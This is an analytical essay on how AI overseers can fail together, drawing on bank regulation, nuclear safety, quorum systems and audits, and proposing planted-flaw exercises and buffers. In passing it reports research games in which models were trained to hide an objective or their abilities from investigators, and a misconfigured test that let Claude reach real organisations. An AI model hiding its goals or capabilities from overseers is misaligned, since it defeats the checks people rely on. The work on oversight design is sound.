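Another objection is that overseers may agree a system is safe simply because it is. Most of the time this is probably true. Suppose 5% of systems have a dangerous flaw, and overseers never object to a safe one. The table shows the chance that a system has a flaw after one, two or three of the overseers in the example have approved it:

| Approvals | If misses are independent | If 30% of misses have a shared cause |
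|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 540 |
| 3 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 630 |

In both columns, more than 99% of unanimous approvals are correct. But if the overseers share a cause of error, the third approval adds very little, and a system that all three have approved is about 30 times as likely to be dangerous as it would be if they were independent. The approvals look the same in either case, so finding out which column is closer to the truth requires evidence other than the overseers' verdicts, such as a flaw discovered later.

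## Ways to make joint failure less likely, and what they cost

Officials can find out how closely overseers' mistakes are linked before a missed flaw does harm. Bank supervisors needed similar information about banks after the 2007–08 crisis, and several methods they tried could be adapted to AI.

### Measuring how banks fall together

Share prices, unlike a bank's own losses, can show whether the bank tends to lose money when other banks do. *Marginal expected shortfall*, which Viral Acharya and three co-authors proposed in 2010, is a bank's average share-price loss on the market's worst days, usually the worst 5%.

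If two banks' shares each lose 10% on 50 days out of 1,000 and do not move on the others, the banks are equally risky when looked at separately. But if 40 of the first bank's bad days are among the market's 50 worst, its marginal expected shortfall is 40/50 × 10%, or 8%. If the second bank's bad days fall at random, only two or three of them coincide with the market's 50 worst, and its marginal expected shortfall is about 0.5%.

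Acharya and his co-authors found that the measure, calculated with data from the year before the crisis, helped predict which American financial firms' shares would fall furthest. Like other measures based on recent prices, it looks reassuring in a boom. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank, its shares may also fall less than the bank's condition warrants.

de Haan, Jin and Zhou (2019), in *Micro-prudential regulation and banks' systemic risk*, used a related measure that splits a bank's sensitivity to a market crash into its own risk and its link to the rest of the system. They compared these with the strictness of each country's banking rules. After the crisis, rules about holding cash and other liquid assets seemed to reduce banks' own risk but had little effect on the link. Stricter capital rules had no reliable relationship with either.

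### Planting known flaws

AI overseers have no share prices to compare, but an official could test how often they all miss the same flaw. The official would hide known flaws in test copies of a model, give the same copies to several overseers, and record how many flaws none of them finds.

Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of flaws, as in the earlier example, and the official plants 100. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only about once in ten exercises. If 30% of their misses have a shared cause, all three will miss about three of the same flaws per exercise. Even two joint misses would be strong evidence that their misses are linked, since independent overseers would produce that many only about once in 200 exercises.

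A result with no joint misses would be harder to interpret. If the true rate of joint misses were 3%, an exercise with 100 planted flaws would still find none about one time in twenty. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 would take thousands of planted flaws, which is a smaller version of the problem Butler and Finelli described for aircraft software.

Researchers have already run small games of this kind. In one that Anthropic published in March 2025, they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth could talk to the model but could not see its internal activity or training data, and it failed to find the objective. In December 2025, researchers from AISI and the research group FAR.AI reported a game in which one team trained some of five models to hide their abilities, and another team could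 not reliably identify which ones. Neither game had enough flaws or teams to measure a rate of joint failure.

People can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so the exercise would not reveal a blind spot they share with the overseers. Each set of flaws would also need replacing once its details leaked into other models' training data, as the problems in SWE-bench Verified did. Somebody other than the overseers would have to pay for the flawed copies and keep the answers secret.

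### Testing the whole system at once

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank would survive a bad scenario. The Bank of England (2024) sought to find out how firms' reactions would affect one another in its system-wide exploratory scenario, the first exercise of its kind. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses.

The scenario covered ten working days. Interest rates on gilts rose by 1.15 percentage points, company bond prices fell sharply and a hedge fund collapsed. Each firm worked out its losses and reported what it would do. The Bank added up the responses, compared what the firms expected of one another, and made the scenario worse to reflect the combined effect of the firms' planned actions. The firms then responded again.

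Their plans were incompatible. Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion in margin calls, and many expected to raise extra cash through *repo*, which is short-term borrowing against bonds. The banks could have lent more but generally did not intend to. An examiner who looked only at a fund's plan would probably have approved it, because the weakness was in the fund's assumption about the banks.

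Gilts held up better than in 2022, but the remedy that protected them moved some of the pressure to company bonds. After the 2022 crisis, officials told LDI funds to keep enough spare assets to withstand a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in gilt rates, and many keep more. When the funds asked pension schemes for money to rebuild these reserves, some schemes sold company bonds to raise it. Together with other firms' sales, this was more than buyers could absorb, and the market for those bonds seized up.

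The Bank concluded that such exercises work, but it was judging its own project, and no comparable shock has tested the results. Firms may behave differently with real money at stake. Their positions also change. The exercise used balance sheets from October 2023, when hedge funds lent more through gilt repo than they borrowed, but during 2024 they became large borrowers.

The exercise also took 17 months from launch to final report. A second exercise, on private lending and privately owned companies, has more than 40 voluntary participants, and the Bank of England expects to publish the final report in early 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering another on AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that shared technologies and suppliers are deepening the links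 between financial firms.

A similar exercise for AI oversight could start with a plausible piece of bad news, such as that models can no longer be monitored through their written reasoning. Developers, evaluators, institutes and regulators would each write down what evidence they would use instead and what they expected the others to do. An evaluator might be counting on the institute's tests while the institute was counting on the developer's records. The exercise would take much less work than a financial one, because nobody would have to model thousands of trades. But it would have to be faster, since developers release several new models in 17 months.

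### Larger buffers where failure matters most

Since the crisis, regulators have required extra capital from banks whose failure would do the most damage. The Basel Committee scores large banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links with other institutions, and how hard their services would be to replace. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together national authorities, publishes the resulting list each year.

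The latest list of global systemically important banks has 29 banks, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Bank of Communications must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China must hold 2%. Only JPMorgan Chase is in a higher group.

Capital absorbs losses from any cause, including those nobody has thought of. In the ten-bank example, doubling each bank's equity stopped a 1% fall in prices from becoming a spiral. But none of the five scores used to set large banks' capital surcharges measures how closely a bank's holdings resemble other banks'. Two large banks with identical portfolios therefore get the same surcharges as two equally large banks with no holdings in common.

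de Haan and colleagues describe an argument that higher requirements could even make banks more alike, because a bank under pressure to reduce its own risk will diversify. They also cite several studies in which banks that actually held more capital posed less systemic risk. The two findings can both be right, since many banks hold more capital than the rules demand.

Banks object to the cost. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, argues in *Financial Trade Associations Support Effort to Improve GSIB Surcharge* that these banks' contribution to economic growth depends on well-calibrated requirements. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changing how it calculates the surcharge. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports that this and related proposals would cut the largest banks' required capital by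 about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion.

For AI, a buffer could be a margin of error in the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person ten hours, but every overseer's tests understate its ability by a third. If safeguards begin when the tests show eight hours, the model can already do twelve-hour tasks. If they begin at six, it can do only nine-hour tasks, so the safeguards arrive in time. The margin works even if nobody knows the tests are wrong. But it also delays safe models, and nobody knows how large a shared error to allow for.

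Anything that many overseers rely on also deserves more checking than each of them would give it. For example, a second contractor could have rebuilt a few of the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems, to see whether the results were the same.

### Paying for difference

In 2009 Acharya argued that a bank's required capital should rise with the correlation between its risks and those of other banks. Regulators could use Beale and colleagues' distance measure for a similar purpose.

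No banking regulator appears to have adopted a rule that rewards banks for being different from one another. The nearest equivalent is a European rule that lets countries require extra capital for one kind of exposure. In 2022, Germany's regulator set a 2% capital buffer on loans secured by German homes, so a bank that lent less against homes needed less extra capital. But the buffer did not depend on how many other banks were making the same kind of loan.

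Regulators have good reasons to hesitate. If two banks have identical portfolios, someone has to decide which one must change, and Raykov's evidence from Canada suggests that holding different assets may not make their losses less similar. Henderson and Spindler (2017) argue in *Taking Systemic Risk Seriously in Financial Regulation* that a bank barred from holding one asset can get around the rule by recreating the same risk with others, and that limiting a bank's size encourages it to make riskier bets.

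They would rather rely on examiners who can stop an activity after it has begun but before it causes losses. They admit that a bank can respond by keeping its risk just below the level at which examiners would act. Close attention is not enough either. Federal examiners spent over 160,000 hours supervising Washington Mutual, which still collapsed in 2008.

Funders could use planted flaws to reward useful differences between AI overseers. Suppose two evaluators each find 90 of 100 planted flaws, and a third finds only 40, including eight that both of the others missed. A funder who paid for each flaw found would drop the third evaluator, but one who paid extra for flaws that nobody else found would keep it. An evaluator that found few flaws, and none that the others missed, would earn little under either scheme. This would work only to the extent that the planted flaws resembled real ones.

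### Different equipment in different places

Nuclear regulators require backup equipment in at least some systems to differ from the equipment it backs up. On 25 February 1983, a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically. Either of two circuit breakers should have been enough to shut it down, but they were the same model and both stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then found that the same failure had happened three days earlier.

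A 1984 NRC rule requires plants of this type to have separate equipment that stops the turbine and starts backup cooling if the reactor fails to shut down. This equipment must be of a different kind from the shutdown system at every stage, from the sensors' output to the device that acts on it.

Keeping backups away from the equipment they support protects against causes that strike one place. After Fukushima, American nuclear plants stored portable pumps and generators away from the equipment they might have to replace, and the industry set up shared depots in Tennessee and Arizona that can send more. The NRC now includes this equipment when it assesses what would happen if a plant lost its outside power.

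The disadvantage of using different types of equipment is that each needs its own spare parts, procedures and training, and staff get less practice with each machine. Each generator in the earlier example fails on 1% of demands, and two identical ones fail together about once in 1,700 demands. Replacing one with a different type might reduce failures from a shared cause to one in 10,000 demands. If the new generator fails 3% of the time because the crew knows it less well, both fail about once in 2,500 demands, which is still better than the identical pair. If it fails more than about 5% of the time, the identical pair is safer.

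In AI testing, the equivalent would be a barrier that does not depend on the test's configuration. When a configuration error connected Claude to the internet, a separate network block run by other staff could have stopped it from reaching real organisations. But some tests need limited internet access, and for each exception both teams would have another setting they could get wrong.

### Listing who could fail together

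A majority vote treats any three overseers as equal to any other three. Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter offered a more precise method in a 1997 paper on computer networks. They considered data stored on several servers, some of which might give false answers because they had broken down or an attacker controlled them.

Earlier methods assumed that any servers could fail, up to a fixed number. Malkhi and Reiter start from a list of *fail-prone sets*, groups of servers that could all fail together, perhaps because they run the same software. They assume that all the faulty servers at any one time belong to a single group on the list. If several servers give the same answer and no single group contains them all, at least one of them must be working, so the answer is reliable.

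The same reasoning works for people. Suppose overseers A, B and C all rely on a developer's safety report, D runs its own tests, and E investigates complaints from users. The groups that could fail together are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. If A, B and C approve a model while D and E object, it passes a majority vote by three to two. But one false statement in the report could explain all three approvals, so they count as one. No group contains both D and E, so at least one of them must be right to object, and the model should not go ahead.

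Votes can also show that the list is incomplete. If A and D approve while B, C and E object, one side must be wrong. But no group on the list contains everyone on either side, so someone has failed for a reason the list doesn't include.

A *quorum system* sets out how many servers must answer and which ones. Malkhi and Reiter's full conditions for such a system are stricter because a computer cannot wait for every server to reply. For data without digital signatures, no four groups on the list may together contain all the servers. If any f servers could fail, the system needs more than 4f servers. The five overseers would not meet this condition, but an official can usually wait for all five verdicts.

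Making the list is the hard part. Financial regulators have made a start by tracking shared suppliers. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, and in November 2025 the European supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical. Cecchetti and colleagues propose labels that show where financial products use AI. If the labels also named the model and its maker, they would help identify groups that could fail together.

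AI overseers might all be vulnerable to the same mistake. If every overseer tests a copy of the model supplied by the developer, and the developer could supply the wrong copy, that one error could invalidate all their approvals. Adding more approvals of the same kind would not guard against it. Someone would have to check separately that the model tested was the model in use.

### Outside audits of AI developers

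Auditors with better access could check that kind of thing. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors proposed that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using the companies' confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

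Legal requirements have developed more slowly. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, but legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it in 2025.

Deeper access would improve each audit, but five auditors with the same access could still make the same mistakes. They would be more useful as a group if they started with different evidence. One might study the training records before reading the developer's own analysis, another might test the model without seeing either, and a third might collect incident reports from customers. They could compare notes after writing down their findings. Each would know less at first and so might miss more flaws. But if their misses became independent, three overseers could each miss up to 31% of flaws and still let fewer through than the three in the earlier example, who each missed 10%.

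Auditors could also use different methods, with some studying a model's internal activity and others its behaviour. But, as with software teams, nobody knows in advance which methods tend to work where the others fail.

The best evidence about who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three co-authors worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of several hundred factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

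Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. It also relied on inspectors who could measure the same chimney again. AI auditors have no such check unless somebody plants flaws for them to find.

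Hiring is harder to vary because few people have the skills. Evaluators could recruit more people from aviation, nuclear power or computer security, who would need time to learn about AI but might question things that former AI developers take for granted. Another option is to rotate evaluators. EU law generally requires large listed companies to change their auditor after ten years, so that a new firm looks at the books. The new firm is most likely to miss something at the start, when it knows less about the company.

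### Common standards

If auditors all work differently, a developer can look for the one most likely to approve its model. Banks that issued mortgage securities could shop for ratings in a similar way, because they chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Common standards make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor and let the public compare one developer with another. They also give new auditors a starting point for their work.

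The argument against worldwide standards is the one Romano made about bank rules, that a mistake in one does damage everywhere. The risk is greater in AI because the methods are so new. A standard written in 2024 might have made SWE-bench Verified compulsory and required monitors to rely on models' written reasoning just as it was becoming less informative.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the standard covers records instead of methods. The NRC's database has strict conditions for what counts as a joint failure, but it doesn't require plants to buy the same pump. AI auditors could choose their own tests and still agree on how to report what they tested, what they could not see, which tools they used, and how many planted flaws and false alarms their methods produced. Without records in a common form, nobody could calculate how often auditors all miss the same thing.

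A minimum level of competence seems worth standardising as well, since the variety Romano favours helps little if it includes auditors who approve everything. Her proposal to let countries depart from the common rules, subject to review, could also work for AI auditors. An auditor who wanted to replace a required test would have to explain why and publish the results. That would take time and money, and the burden would be greatest for small evaluators with unusual methods.

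### When another safeguard does harm

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. He was writing about nuclear sites, where many people wanted more guards after the September 2001 attacks.

He argues in part that a new safeguard can introduce a new cause of failure. In 1966 a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Adding guards raises the chance that one of them will help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a force of 200 has about an 18% chance. Adding AI evaluators poses a similar problem, because anyone who receives an unreleased model or details of its weaknesses could leak them.

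Sagan also thought that people do less when they believe others are on duty. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. An evaluator who knows that a government institute will test the same model may likewise skip a slow test.

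His remaining concern is that people take more risks when they feel protected. The joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings, and managers tolerated damage to the first partly because there was a second. On the morning of 28 January 1986, cold had stiffened both rings in one joint of *Challenger*'s right-hand booster. Both failed to seal, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

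A developer could make the same mistake with overseers. Suppose one in 100 of its models has a dangerous flaw, and a single overseer misses 10% of flaws, so one model in 1,000 is dangerous and gets through. The developer adds two more overseers and assumes that all three err independently, which would reduce the figure to one in 100,000. Feeling safer, it develops riskier models, one in ten of which has a dangerous flaw. It calculates that only one model in 10,000 will now be dangerous and get through. But if 30% of the overseers' misses have a shared cause, the true figure is about one in 330, roughly three times the rate with one overseer and the original, less risky models.

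Sagan's critics point to organisations with very good safety records that rely on redundancy. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, where several people watch the same operation and any of them can stop it. They credited this overlap with part of the organisations' success. The fall in joint failures at American nuclear plants also shows that redundant systems can become safer over time. These cases are compatible with Sagan's view, because he argued that redundancy can backfire, not that it never works.

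The arithmetic is somewhat reassuring about shirking. In the three-overseer example, each could become careless enough to miss about 43% of flaws, far more than 10%, before the three together did worse than one careful overseer. This calculation assumes that any of the three can stop a release and that carelessness does not make them miss the same flaws.

Overseers would find it harder to shirk if each submitted a signed verdict and a list of what they had checked before seeing anyone else's verdict. An official who planted flaws for them to find would soon notice if one had stopped looking. Limiting what each evaluator receives would reduce the danger of leaks but make the tests somewhat worse. Risk-taking is harder to prevent because the developer decides how much risk to take. A regulator that let developers take more risk in return for more oversight would need to base the allowance on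 how many planted flaws every overseer had missed. If it counted overseers instead, a developer could earn a larger allowance by hiring more of the same kind.
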